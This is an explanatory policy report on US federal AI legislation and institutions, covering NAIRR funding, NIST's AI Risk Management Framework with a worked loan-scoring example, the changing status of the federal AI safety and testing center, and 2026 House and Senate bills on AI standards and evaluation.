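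The $35 million is far less than the $2.6 billion the task force proposed, but it pays mainly for coordination and user support, while most of the larger sum would have bought computing and other resources. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs, which will work with the operations centre. NAIRR still depends heavily on voluntary contributions from its partners.

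The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. The Science Committee first approved a version in September 2024, in a package of nine AI bills, but it did not become law. In June 2026 the committee approved a new version, H.R. 2385, 29 to 0. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who now chairs the Research and Technology Subcommittee, offered the replacement text, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. The committee's record lists no amendment by Stevens to any of the ten AI bills considered at the meeting.

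The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would add a new title to the 2020 Act. NSF would have to establish NAIRR if its director judged the pilot successful, and could choose an outside organisation to operate it. Researchers, teachers and students at American institutions could apply for access, and so could small businesses with federal funding. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

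The text authorizes no specific sum, and agencies would contribute computing or money only "as practicable and appropriate". It would make NAIRR harder for a future administration to drop, but would not settle who pays for it. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Martin Heinrich, who also sponsored the 2019 Senate bill. In August 2026, the House committee's page listed committee approval as the latest step for H.R. 2385.

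### Coordination without control of budgets

In a January 2026 letter to Obernolte and Stevens, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank that favours limited government, criticized the reliance on OSTP. In the foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026), he calls OSTP's coordination "inherently fragile" because the office has no regulatory authority, a limited budget and leaders who change with the administration. He was writing about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, much of which has no basis in statute. He recommends reauthorizing the 2020 Act with lasting coordination, reporting duties and funding authority.

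The argument is convincing, but the Act's history suggests that a statute would only partly solve the problem. The Initiative Office has had a statutory basis since 2021 and still depends on OSTP and borrowed staff. The advisory committee and the strategic plan missed their statutory deadlines without consequence. GAO found a similar pattern under other federal AI rules. In 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out those rules, and by July 2025 only three agencies had acted on a total of four recommendations.

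Congress also has good reasons not to give a White House office control of research budgets. NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy have different missions, and Congress decides what each may spend. An office that could move their money would take power from agency heads and from the appropriators, who would be unlikely to agree. Voluntary coordination has also produced some results. Several departments helped pay for the institutes, and 14 agencies joined NSF in the computing pilot without being legally required to. Nabil himself calls OSTP's coordination "meaningful".

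These successes involved agencies that wanted to take part, so they show little about whether OSTP could get a reluctant one to join. Enforcing the existing reporting duties would be a modest reform. If Congress received the annual spending reports on time and published them, it could at least see which agencies were spending less than authorized.

The Science Committee said in January 2026 that its hearing with Kratsios would inform a reauthorization of the 2020 Act. In June, the committee approved a version of the CREATE AI Act that would amend the 2020 Act but would not renew NSF's authorizations or extend the Initiative beyond 2031.

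## NIST's work on AI standards and risk

The Act authorized far less money for NIST than for NSF, but it gave NIST more specific tasks, some with deadlines. The best-known result is the AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST develops measurements, test methods and technical guidelines. Its experts also sit on the committees where companies, universities and governments agree on standards. NIST cannot inspect or fine AI companies, or order them to follow its guidance. Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States, and these become binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. When the House Science Committee approved its package of AI bills in June 2026, it stressed that it was preserving NIST's "nonregulatory role".

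### What the Act requires of NIST

As introduced, H.R. 6216 included a finding that AI lacked standards and benchmarks for evaluating systems before and after deployment. NIST was already working on AI standards under the 2019 executive order, and the Act added several specific products to that work.

The NIST provisions are now in title 15 of the U.S. Code. The main duties are these:

- **Risk management:** NIST had until January 1, 2023, to work with other organisations on a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, which it must update periodically.
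- **Data sharing:** By January 1, 2022, it had to write guidance on voluntary arrangements for companies, research centres and federal agencies to share data for AI research.
- **Dataset records:** By the same date it had to develop best practices for documenting training data, including where the data came from, what uses are authorized and which groups of people are missing.
- **Standards bodies:** NIST must take part in developing AI standards, and try to ensure that the process is open and the standards promote trustworthy AI.

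NIST must also support standards for testing AI systems and their training data for bias. The framework must define terms such as explainability, safety, privacy and fairness in ways that work across all sectors, but it must not require anyone to use a particular product.

NIST had to produce the guidance, but much of the underlying research was left to its director's discretion. The director "may" support research on how AI systems withstand attacks, how to audit them and how to document models. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added the option of building testbeds to study how AI systems fail.

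Another section of the U.S. Code, also from the Act, requires NIST to consult universities, companies, civil society and all levels of government. NIST must also seek advice from experts in social science, ethics and law, and give the public a chance to comment.

### The money

The Act authorized these sums for NIST's AI work:

| Fiscal year | Authorized |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $64.0 million |
| 2022 | $70.4 million |
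| 2023 | $77.4 million |
| 2024 | $85.2 million |
| 2025 | $93.7 million |
| Total | $390.7 million |

The first figure is the one in Horn's floor amendment, and the later ones rise by 10% a year. The total is about 8% of what the Act authorized for NSF, but $64 million a year was a substantial sum for NIST, which had a budget of just over $1 billion.

As with NSF, it is unclear how much of this amount NIST received, because Congress funds the agency's laboratories through a broad research account. Without the interagency committee's spending figures, nobody can tell whether Congress fully funded the Act's NIST provisions.

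### How the framework works

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the drafting. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency began with a public request for information, then held several workshops and published drafts for comment. NIST also drew on principles for federal use of AI that Trump set out in a December 2020 executive order. It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the Act's deadline, along with a playbook of suggested actions.

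The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. To help organisations achieve these, it sorts their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to the reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

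A lender might want to buy a system that scores loan applicants by predicting from their financial history whether they will repay.

"Govern" covers the lender's organisation. Managers would make someone accountable for the system, decide who can approve it or switch it off, and write down how much risk they will accept. NIST does not set that level, so a lender with a high tolerance for error can follow the same steps as a cautious one.

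The lender would do most of the "map" work before buying the system. It would record what the system is for, whom it affects and where it could go wrong. For example, a model trained on past borrowers has no repayment data on people the lender turned away, and an applicant's address can stand in for race. The lender might decide at this point not to buy the system. If the seller refuses to disclose its training data, NIST cannot force it to.

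Testing comes next, under "measure". The lender could run the system on old loans not used in training and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the system would have rejected 8% of the men and 12% of the women among past borrowers who repaid. Under the framework, the lender would look for such a gap, record it, and repeat the test as the economy changes. The framework has no rule for deciding whether a gap of four percentage points is too large.

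Under "manage", the lender decides what to do about the gap. It could have the model retrained, send borderline applications to a loan officer or drop the system. It could also accept the gap, record its reasons and keep using the system while watching for complaints and further problems.

No one can penalise the lender merely for skipping these steps in the framework. However, federal law bans discrimination by race or sex in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A regulator could act on the lender's results, but would have to rely on that law. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) confirms that no financial regulator has made the framework a rule. The consultancy still recommends using the framework to organise compliance with the demands that regulators do make.

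### Changes since 2023

The framework predates most companies' use of chatbots and image generators. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write guidance on generative AI, and on July 26, 2024, the agency published a supplement called the Generative AI Profile. It covers 12 risks, including false statements presented as fact, leaks of personal data, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. NIST has kept the profile on its website even though Trump rescinded Biden's order.

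In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the agency must remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The Act limits how far such a revision can go. It requires the framework to address fairness and bias, so NIST would still have to cover those subjects after deleting the language on diversity. NIST can drop misinformation and climate change because the Act mentions neither. The plan names only the framework, although the Generative AI Profile also covers harmful bias, environmental effects and information integrity.

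NIST had not published version 2.0 by May 2026, and its website still describes the revision as in progress. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices when they use AI.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's main page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

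Some states have given the framework legal weight. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with the Generative AI Profile. These defences give companies a reason to follow the framework and keep records, though neither law makes it compulsory.

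In May 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to apply the framework when they use AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 2020 Act does not require this.

### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST to test advanced AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Act did not create the institute, and FedScoop points out that Congress has never formally authorized it.

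By October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its place in the government was uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the center.

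In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

An administration can rename or redirect the center without asking Congress, because no statute defines the center's job. It can also rewrite the framework, but only Congress can remove the requirement to have one or NIST's other duties under the Act.

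### What the 2026 bills would add

Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 27. It would write CAISI into the 2020 Act, with $10 million for fiscal year 2027 and an end date after six years. The center would study how to measure the reliability, security and safety of AI systems, with help from a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups. The center could not require companies to share data.

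The bill would also require NIST to set up a website to help American companies find and join international standards projects. The agency would award grants covering up to half the cost of hosting standards meetings in the United States, from a total of $5 million over five years.

Another section of the bill would address the gap shown by the lending example by requiring NIST to define methods for setting reasonable risk tolerances for different uses of AI. NIST would also publish recommendations on how developers should document models, report their limitations and disclose their security testing. Following this guidance would still be voluntary. The section would not renew or otherwise change the 2020 Act's funding authorization for NIST.

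The bill combines more than 20 proposals and follows up on a report by a House task force on AI. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists Stevens among the task force's 24 members. Lieu and Obernolte were the bill's only sponsors when they introduced it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is narrower and has moved further. It was introduced on June 18, and the Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST and authorize $20 million a year. The provision would expire after five years.

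This center would concentrate on national and economic security. Developers could voluntarily agree to let it test their systems, in classified settings if necessary, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would also evaluate models from foreign adversaries and compare their abilities with those of American models. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts at higher salaries than the government normally pays.

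Both bills bar governments from using the information companies provide to regulate those companies. This should make companies more willing to let NIST test their models, but it also means that if a test revealed a serious danger, regulators couldn't use the result against the developer.

Six of the other nine bills that the committee approved in June would also assign work to NIST. They cover data for training AI, templates for documenting models, the detection of AI-generated content, reports of flaws in AI systems, workforce skills, and the energy and water use of data centres. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues have a separate bill to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk reports that they introduced it in February 2026, after a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024.

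### The dispute over voluntary standards

Critics argue that voluntary standards let companies judge their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The lending example supports the criticism, since the lender chooses the tests, the acceptable error rate and the remedy.

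The framework is vague partly because hospitals, banks and software companies all use it, and no single error rate would suit them all. Agencies with enforcement power would have to write rules setting precise limits for each sector. Regulators can use the framework to decide what to ask about, but it doesn't define which answers are acceptable.

Defenders reply that guidance can keep up with the technology better than legislation can. The record partly supports this. NIST published the Generative AI Profile 20 months after the release of ChatGPT, while Congress has yet to authorize a federal AI testing center that a Senate committee backed in 2024. But the revision that the White House requested in July 2025 has been slow. A new administration can also rewrite guidance for political reasons more easily than it can change a law.

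Defenders also argue, more convincingly, that later laws can cite voluntary standards. Colorado and Texas could refer to NIST's work instead of writing their own technical guidance. News From The States describes members of Congress and experts pointing to NIST's guidelines as a model for federal rules. However, courts may struggle to decide whether a company "substantially complies" with a document that sets no threshold for compliance.

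A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go beyond voluntary guidance by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and reports on their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also have to hire outside auditors, certified by CAISI, to check their compliance. This would address the critics' complaint about self-assessment more directly than either of the other House bills, though developers would still choose which certified auditor to hire. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, five times the annual sum in H.R. 9363.

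There is little evidence of how many organisations use the framework. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations. NIST also collects examples from organisations that use the framework. These accounts show that some companies find it useful, but organisations that ignore it have little reason to say so. The accounts also don't show whether the framework has made any AI system safer.

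The Act requires NIST to provide case studies of the framework in use, but not to measure how widely companies have adopted it. H.R. 9363 would direct its new center to assess whether AI developers follow voluntary standards and what stops them, though it would not require the center to publish the results.
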